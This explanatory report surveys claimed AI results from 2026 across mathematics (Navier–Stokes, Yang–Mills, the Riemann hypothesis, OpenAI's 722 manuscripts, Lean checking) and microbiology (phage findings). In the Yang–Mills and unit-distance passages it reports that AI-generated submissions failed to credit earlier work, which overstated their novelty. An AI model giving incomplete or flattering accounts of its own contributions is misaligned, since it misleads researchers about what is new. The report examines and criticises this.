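The forced approach to blowup came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups driven by forces that are not smooth enough for the prize problem. Terence Tao's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026) explains their strategy. They start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying correction, chosen so that the flow changes a lot while the force changes very little. They then repeat this with ever finer corrections until the flow blows up.

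Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, set out to extend this method to smooth forces. They worked as a private collaboration, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Buckmaster, progress was slow for most of a year, until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They checked the proof in Lean a week later.

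They published it earlier than planned, on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement. Tao wrote that day that their method had "a high likelihood of also extending to Navier-Stokes". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that they also reported a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but held it back because checking was unfinished.

Buckmaster says that OpenAI staff told him about their proof on 6 September. He was alarmed that it used a smooth force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route and did not think a model would find it in a few days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He says that he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He also says that the staff first told him the model had simply been given the problem,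 and that he learned of the larger team effort during the conversation.

Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts, and he did not accuse it of doing so. He had not yet seen OpenAI's proof.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and it recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler result. It also says it offered a joint announcement, but Buckmaster describes the offers differently and says one would have left Alpöge out as an author. In its first statement, OpenAI said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not "rule out" the possibility.

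A few days later an OpenAI spokesperson told the Australian broadcaster ABC that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician on the social network Mastodon, asked about the months before that. The answer matters, but the denial covers the most important period, which includes 15 August. So if the statement is accurate, the pair's finished Euler proof cannot have reached the model through Codex. Their earlier drafts could at most have pointed it towards the forced route.

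There are two other reasons to think the agents found their own proof. First, OpenAI says the agents solved the unforced Euler problem, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done. Second, the methods appear to differ. In a post about the pair's work, Tao (2026) explained that the fine waves hardly affect the larger flow beneath them. The Fudan mathematicians say the oscillations in OpenAI's construction cancel the part of the main vortex's motion that would otherwise require an infinite force.

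The forced route is also weaker evidence than Buckmaster suggested. Variants C and D of the official problem allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave every variant to some of its agents. The agents could also read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers online, so they did not need private drafts to learn of the method.

OpenAI could settle most of this by letting an outside auditor search for the pair's drafts in the training data of the model and of any earlier model it was built from. The agents' messages and the list of web pages they opened would show when they took up the forced approach and what they had read by then. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would reveal what the staff suggested but not what the model had learned in training. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the model had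 been trained on the drafts.

### The unforced equations

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge went further than OpenAI had. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports their two new proofs, both written with heavy use of AI and checked in Lean. One, with Matei Coiculescu, shows that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The other shows the same for Navier–Stokes.

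The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that specialists had expected to work. A computer first builds an approximate flow that nearly repeats itself at ever smaller scales as the blowup approaches. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Tao considered the Euler paper readable but wrote that the Navier–Stokes paper still needed work to become a "proper, professionally written proof". When *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* appeared, the pair had not released the numerical part, which others would need to reuse the method.

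An earlier paper in the same project, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), concerns fluid moving through a porous material and describes how people and AI shared the work. Its authors used Claude to identify the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's proof and to reproduce it. Claude's first version of the new result was overly complicated, and the authors simplified it using many ideas of their own. They left much of the writing and the tracking of constants to Claude and Codex.

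This way of working makes it harder to say which ideas came from the AI, but it means there are people who can explain the result. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Weather forecasts and other practical calculations do not depend on the answer, so much of the problem's value lies in the ideas people develop while trying to solve it.

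### Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry some of nature's forces. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote the first version in 1954. The best-known example covers gluons, which hold the quarks inside protons and neutrons together. Gluons have no rest mass, yet most of the mass of ordinary matter comes from the motion and interaction of particles like these, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*.

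Physicists have used the theory for decades, and experiments agree with its predictions. But physicists calculate with approximations, and nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory they approximate exists. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the official problem, which has two parts. One is to construct the theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) and prove that it meets the standard mathematical requirements. The other is to prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero even though the underlying gluons have none.

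In late October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof of the first part of the Yang–Mills prize problem. The proof covers the pure theory, which contains the force carriers but no quarks. The mass gap was still open in late November, so the full problem was too.

A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had helped write the official problem. The committee's main job was to check that the definitions and theorem in the Lean code meant what physicists and mathematicians normally mean by them.

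Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported on 25 November 2026, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The AI had therefore constructed the right theory, but people had to work out what would count as showing this. Checking the proof in Lean would not have revealed the problem, because the weaker theorem was also true.

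The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work that its construction uses. The committee's statement does not identify that work or estimate how much of the proof came from it. The finding is still significant because the specialists who made it had checked and accepted the result and had no competing claim to it. As with the unit distance proof, a reader who relied on the AI's references would have overestimated how much was new.

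The committee had withheld the material while it checked the mathematics and who deserved credit for it. After criticism, it released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed, and said the physics community should decide on a policy for such cases.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread out. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. A known formula estimates how many there are below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, the error in that estimate is never much larger than the square root of x. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is one million.

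Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and can be extended to complex numbers s. Some values of s make the function zero. The hypothesis says that all of these zeros, apart from a set of well-understood exceptions, lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2.

AI systems had been getting closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis for months. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove it, but improved a longstanding lower bound for the share of zeros on the critical line, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What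 Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had managed to understand that proof.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes his announcement as a four-page note. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines, which also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. There is no paper to read, although a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called that version an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

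#### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge, a number theorist, guided the work as well as choosing the problem. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance.

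The proof is therefore a joint result. Alpöge could not have written 17 million lines of Lean, and Claude supplied at least one idea he considered essential. But his account does not show whether Claude would have found the right setting without him. Anthropic employs him and makes Claude, so a record of their sessions would be stronger evidence than a summary from either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out that people had often named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Critics therefore have less reason to argue here, as they could about earlier results, that AI companies try many famous problems and publicise the ones that happen to suit AI.

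#### How others checked it

The checking took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches Mathlib's statement. Finally, several proof checkers, some written independently in other programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

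Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 parts of the library compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no added assumptions. Sutherland ran these checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, but the programs that accepted the proof do not depend on an AI model's judgement.

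An attempted proof written by a human was received very differently the same day. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. People could read the argument, but it was not yet a proof. About eight hours later, Torres notes, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

#### Which earlier ideas it uses

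Tao wrote that, on a very early look, the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The Langlands program is a large set of results and conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

The proof is long partly because the library builds directly only on Mathlib, so it has to include proofs of any earlier theory it uses that Mathlib lacks. Many of the 17 million lines may therefore translate known mathematics into Lean, so the length doesn't measure how much is new.

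The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the proof's main ideas. Tao noted that, unlike proofs generated by AI alone, this one has a human author to ask. Number theorists can rely on the hypothesis in their own proofs, but they cannot use the methods that proved it until someone explains the argument.

### Independence and earlier human work

A Lean proof doesn't show where its steps came from, so judging how independently an AI system worked takes other evidence. The three projects differ in how much of this evidence is available. OpenAI described its Navier–Stokes project in some detail. For the Riemann hypothesis project, the evidence is mainly Alpöge's account, and for Yang–Mills it is mainly the committee's finding that credit was missing.

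Even a complete log would show which papers an agent opened but not what the model had retained from its training. Finding no trace of a document in the training data would be strong evidence that the model had not copied it. Finding the document there would prove much less, since models train on enormous amounts of text and may not use a particular page. Comparing proofs can reveal copied steps but can easily miss a borrowed hint. Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem, for example, was to look for a counterexample, and a hint that short would leave no trace in the finished proof.

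Reading earlier work does not make a result less new. Buckmaster and Alpöge also started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and said so. Failing to cite such work is unfair to the people who did it, and similar complaints have followed AI findings in microbiology. The harder question for knowledge collapse is how far an AI system could have gone if nobody had found the approach first. If AI mostly completes research programmes that people began, it will have less to work on once fewer people start them.

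Researchers could test whether an AI system can extend the knowledge frontier on its own by training a model only on text from before a human breakthrough, cutting off its internet access, and seeing whether it makes the same breakthrough. Publishing the prompts would show whether anyone had steered it. None of the three projects was set up this way, and in such a test for the Riemann hypothesis, the model would have to do without both Alpöge's months of guidance and the papers Claude had read.

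## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and the three it withdrew

Famous solutions are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds at research, because a company can try many problems and announce only the ones it solved. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is more informative because the company said how many problems it had tried. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the successful results into 372 groups, a success rate of about 9%.

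OpenAI's earlier collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came out around the start of August with a Lean proof for each result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

### What OpenAI counted as a result

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a problem counted if the model had solved it or made "substantial progress" on it. The 722 manuscripts cover 372 problems because some problems led to several papers.

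*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown. By OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. A special case answers the question only under extra conditions, for example in three dimensions but not in all. The remaining 10% or so must be other kinds of progress. If only full solutions count, the success rate falls from 9% to about 6%.

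Partial progress can still be important. One unsolved problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have known for decades that seven colours are enough, and since 2018 that four are too few. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists a paper showing that five are also too few, which would leave six or seven as the minimum.

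AI disproved three conjectures between May and October, each with a single counterexample. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%), and most of the others are general proofs. The model's success therefore did not depend mainly on searching for counterexamples.

The importance of the solved problems is harder to measure. Leech and colleagues report that 90 of them are among the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models produced that ranking.

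The release also contained the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is a poor example of what the model could do with one prompt. OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure for this result, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the proof needed far more computing. The 199-page paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, there are none below 1/8 either, apart from the well-understood exceptions, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip where the other zeros could lie.

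The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is recombination in the weak sense. The proof still surprised specialists. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that no one had imagined proving this result without also proving the full hypothesis.

### What the success rate leaves out

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people contributed much less than they did to the Navier–Stokes proof, where OpenAI's staff passed ideas between groups of agents. But Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. Without the other prompts, outsiders cannot tell whether they included useful hints or how many times OpenAI ran them.

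The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and its announcement does not explain how it chose them. The model would seem more capable if tested on problems that looked solvable than on the most famous ones. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The rate may have dropped to 9% because the problems were harder, so the drop does not show that the model got worse.

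The reported computing cost covers only the successes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. The ten results from August cost about $200 each, within that range.

However, OpenAI tried nearly 11 problems for every result. If each failed attempt took as much computing as a successful one, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 with the failures included. Even the higher figure is far less than the millions of dollars that OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

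None of these figures includes the time mathematicians need to read and check the papers. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that mathematicians did not ask for this work.

### The sign error

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, the day after it published them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the cause was one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other manuscripts used.

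One of the withdrawn papers was about Weil classes, an important test case for the Hodge conjecture. That conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, is roughly that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it.

A wrong sign can ruin a long proof because many geometric arguments count things as +1 or −1 and need the total to be zero. Suppose a paper counts one contribution as +1 and another as −1, then applies a theorem that requires a total of zero. If the first contribution is really −1, the total is −2 and the theorem does not apply. Everything that relied on the theorem is then unproved, although it may still be true.

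Other papers in the release also depend on one another. One addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The model's 62-page answer for fractions relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. A mistake in either could therefore remove more than one result from the 372, just as the sign error affected three papers.

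By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had also counted 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at the frontier. These and the three withdrawn papers make up about 2% of the manuscripts. The true share with errors could be much higher, because so few days had passed and many of the papers are long and specialised. *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

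The number of withdrawals was still three on 12 November, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. None of the three papers had Lean code, so the error did not affect a computer-checked theorem.

Later work has confirmed some of the most important results. One is a faster way to multiply square matrices, which are n-by-n tables of numbers. For large n, the best earlier method took about n^2.37 steps, and the model's takes about n^2.25. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Maier reports that outside researchers have since proved the new result again, and that a second AI-generated proof in November showed that no method can do better. Another result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function, follows from the full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved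 six weeks later.

### How much of the release Lean has checked

Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results (about 156 of 372) come with a complete Lean proof, while Xena says that around 45% of the papers (about 325 of 722) come with some Lean code, including papers whose code is incomplete. The figures are compatible because they count different things. They also date from a month apart, and OpenAI had said that it would keep adding Lean proofs.

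Xena gives a third count, of 290 theorems with Lean code. This is lower than the number of papers, perhaps because some papers share a theorem. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and according to Xena, the company appears to have published before some of the Lean work was finished.

One such paper gives a proof of the whole of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena considers the corollary an impressive result in its own right. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer suspected that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which links the shapes of spaces to a kind of algebra, also proves only part of the paper's result.

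A similar gap appeared in December. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that any smooth space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to the standard sphere. Mathematicians call a counterexample an exotic sphere. OpenAI released a Lean proof that one exists, along with six papers, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The papers also include an argument that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, which the Lean proof does not establish.

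### What a Lean proof guarantees

A Lean proof guarantees that the theorem, as coded, follows from the axioms and definitions in the code, as long as Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, works correctly. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it independently.

This second check is useful because the kernel can have faults. Xena cites a recent soundness bug, an error that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. An invalid proof that one faulty kernel accepts is much less likely to pass several checkers written by different people, such as those that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

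A more common problem is that the theorem in the code may differ from the one in the paper. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false because it does not exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any proof of it.

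Lean would accept no proof in that example, because the statement is false. A true statement that says too little is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it. This can happen when a definition accidentally describes something that does not exist. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. The first version of OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem was true but too weak, which is a milder form of this problem.

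Such mistakes are easy to find when the statement is short and uses definitions that experts have already vetted. The Lean statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Mistakes are much harder to find in other subjects. Xena describes an attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean that needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. This may be why the withdrawn paper on Weil classes had no Lean check. If so, Lean checks are most often missing in the subjects where people also find errors hardest to spot.

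The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is an extreme case. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of it, but to confirm that the statement is right, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these lines define the sporadic groups, a few exceptions that fit no general pattern. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked those definitions.

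According to Xena, the proof itself is the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The theorem is that the list is complete. If one definition described the wrong group, a real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false, and Lean would have rejected the proof. This reasoning does not work for most theorems, because a mistaken definition can easily leave a statement that is true but weaker.

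Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but an ordinary computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which could handle the proof. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run these tests on OpenAI's release, although Xena's author saw no reason to expect them to fail.

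### Old solutions to Erdős problems

A correct proof is not always new. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, which Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes as obscure, but GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as open, meaning only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and OpenAI's staff thought this meant that none existed.

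Adam's software made the same mistake with yeast genes when its database was incomplete. Both systems were still useful, since a forgotten solution does little good until someone finds it, but GPT-5 had added nothing to what was already in print.

People can make this mistake too. De Moura also gives the example of Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, who solved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write a Lean proof. While preparing their paper, they found that Marshall Hall had published a different solution about 30 years before Erdős posed the problem. Lean could confirm that both solutions were correct, but establishing which came first required searching the literature.

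Mathematicians now count AI solutions to Erdős problems more carefully. Tao hosts a public list that separates AI solutions with no known precedent from those that AI found in published work or unknowingly repeated. An entry can move from the first group to the second if someone later finds an earlier published solution.

The 372 results in OpenAI's release need the same treatment, and their reference lists may not be enough. OpenAI has said it will improve citations in future releases, and specialists had already found credit missing from its unit distance paper.

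## Two microbiology findings that human teams say they reached first

In two microbiology cases, a literature search could not have shown that an AI result was old, because the human teams who say they reached it first had not yet published their work. In February 2025, Google announced that its AI co-scientist had reproduced an unpublished finding by biologists at Imperial College London, who had given it the question as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had found an unusual pattern in viral DNA, and a biologist in Copenhagen said that his team already knew of it.

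Both cases concern phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody disputes that the Imperial team had its answer first. The Copenhagen case is harder to judge, partly because the biologist had been discussing his research with the AI model that later made the finding.

### How the same DNA reached different species

A typical phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each tail fits only certain bacteria, so most phages infect a narrow range of them.

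Some stretches of bacterial DNA use phages to spread. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial study a group of these called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands). A cf-PICI sits in a bacterium's chromosome until a phage becomes active in the cell. The cf-PICI then copies itself and packs the copies into capsids encoded by its own genes. But it has no genes for a complete tail, so it has to use tails from phages.

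This should confine a cf-PICI to the bacteria that its usual phage can infect. Yet biologists had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species. The puzzle matters medically because such elements can carry genes that make bacteria more harmful.

The Imperial team found that the capsids can leave the cell without tails and acquire tails outside it, including from phages that infect other species. The new tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter. Lingchen He, Jonasz Patkowski and colleagues published the experiments in 2025, in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*. The team had already found this answer but had not published it when it tested Google's system.

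### How the co-scientist ranks its ideas

The co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), is a group of agents that run on Google's Gemini model. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between experts, and another reviews each proposal for errors and novelty. Other agents group similar ideas, rewrite the most promising ones and collect common criticisms to guide the next round. The system can also consult specialist databases and AlphaFold, according to *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026).

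An agent ranks the hypotheses by comparing them in pairs and scoring them with Elo ratings, the method used to rank chess players. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points and gains points when it wins a comparison. Under the usual Elo formula, a hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time.

A language model picks the winner of each contest, so a high rating means only that the model tended to choose that hypothesis over others. Gottweis and colleagues found that higher-rated answers to a set of difficult science questions were more often correct, but those questions had known answers. Answers to open questions in biology have to be tested in the laboratory, and the co-scientist does not run experiments.

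### What the Imperial test showed

The team asked the system how cf-PICIs spread between species and gave it one page of background, which cited two papers. One paper described the discovery of cf-PICIs, and the other described a method for finding similar elements in bacterial genomes.

About two days later, the system returned its ranked hypotheses. The top one was that cf-PICI capsids can combine with tails from a wide range of phages. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this matched the mechanism the team had confirmed. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

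The system produced only the idea in its two days. The team's decade on the problem also included the experiments that showed the answer was right, so the comparison news reports made between the two times is misleading.

How much of that idea was new is also debatable. In 2023 the same team had published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. The prompt cited this paper, which reported the discovery of cf-PICIs, and its title alone contains much of the answer. Michael Le Page pointed this out in New Scientist in 2025, and noted that the team had believed in 2023 that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages in the same cell. The system may have found the right answer because it overlooked this supposed limit.

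Penadés accepted that everything the system needed was already in print, but in separate pieces that the system put together. This is recombination in the weak sense, like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. The remaining step was short, but it was not obvious to the specialists who wrote the 2023 paper.

Another reason for caution is that the people who wrote the prompt knew the answer, so the prompt could contain a hint they didn't intend. They chose two papers from the phage literature, and one was about stealing tails. Researchers who didn't know the answer might have chosen papers that pointed elsewhere.

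The system's other suggestions could add more to knowledge than its first one. Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues say that some of them opened new lines of research in their laboratories, and the team did not already have an answer in those cases.

### Tests where nobody knew the answer

Researchers have since tested the co-scientist on open questions. Thakur describes a study published in Nature in May 2026, in which the co-scientist suggested existing medicines and other compounds as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Researchers tested some of the suggestions on four lab-grown lines of leukaemia cells, with non-cancerous cells for comparison. One compound, KIRA6, worked best against one line and less well against two others.

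In an earlier study, from 2025, researchers looked for drugs to treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term injury. They tested 25 drugs on liver organoids, small three-dimensional tissues grown from human cells. The co-scientist had recommended three drugs that affect gene regulation, and two of them significantly reduced scarring.

These results are more useful than the Imperial match for judging what the system adds, because nobody already had the answers in unpublished work. They are also much weaker findings. The Imperial team had established a mechanism, whereas an effect on cells or organoids is an early reason to keep testing a drug. Many drugs that pass such tests later fail in patients.

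People still chose the goals, selected the candidates and ran the experiments. A different system, Robin, is also used after the first results come in. In a study of dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision, Robin suggested helping certain retinal cells clear away debris. After the first experiments, it recommended measuring which genes became more active in cells treated with a compound called Y-27632. One was a gene for a protein that moves fats out of cells, which gave the researchers a new clue. Robin then proposed two more drugs, one of which, ripasudil, also raised the gene's activity.

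### What Anthropic's agents found

Anthropic set up a biology laboratory in the spring of 2026 and introduced it on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which points out that many important tools in biology began with someone noticing something odd in nature. One example is CRISPR, a defence system that bacteria use against viruses. Biologists first noticed it as an unusual series of repeats in bacterial DNA. Between the repeats, the bacterium stores fragments of DNA from past invaders. It copies these into short pieces of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, which guide a protein to cut matching DNA. Scientists later turned this system into a tool for editing genes.

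The preprint behind the announcement, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), explains why language models might help find more systems like this. Biologists normally search large databases with software that looks for relatives of known systems and sorts them by features chosen in advance. Such software misses unusual features that its designers did not think to include. A human expert might notice them, but no expert can read billions of sequences.

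Anthropic's scientists gave the agents a single brief, to look for new systems involving reverse transcriptases in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to fight viruses. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions of the model Claude Mythos 5. In each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

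The run used about 216 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number OpenAI's agents produced on Navier–Stokes. That is few enough that a laboratory could repeat the search for many other enzyme families.

An agent found the pattern that Anthropic announced while following a tangent. It was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase when it noted that it could see a repeat "by eye". According to Constantin, the agent counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar before writing up the find for people to review.

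Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of repeats. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic says Claude was apparently the first to notice the partner gene and the repeats. Each repeating unit is about 200 DNA letters long, and a row has 3 to 21 of them. Unlike CRISPR, ART has no cas genes nearby, which encode the proteins that carry out CRISPR's work.

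Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that, in data others had already published on a phage infecting *Staphylococcus*, up to 8% of the phage's RNA consisted of these short RNAs a quarter of an hour into the infection. A virus that makes so much of something probably uses it, but the measurement doesn't show what for. The team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

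The comparison with CRISPR is therefore based on how the DNA is arranged. According to Constantin, Anthropic argues that only a handful of known systems combine these features and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study ART, but so few examples cannot show that ART does the same. Anthropic's page about the discovery, last modified on 28 October, still describes the function as unknown.

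### Whether noticing a pattern counts as a discovery

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called ART a "Claude-led discovery" and said it could be a new way to edit genes. Some biologists objected. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. He argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

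The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. A Japanese team reported the repeats in 1987. Experiments did not show that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. The agents' finding is comparable, at most, to the 1987 report. Even then, most odd repeats have not led to a new technology, and biologists remember CRISPR because it did.

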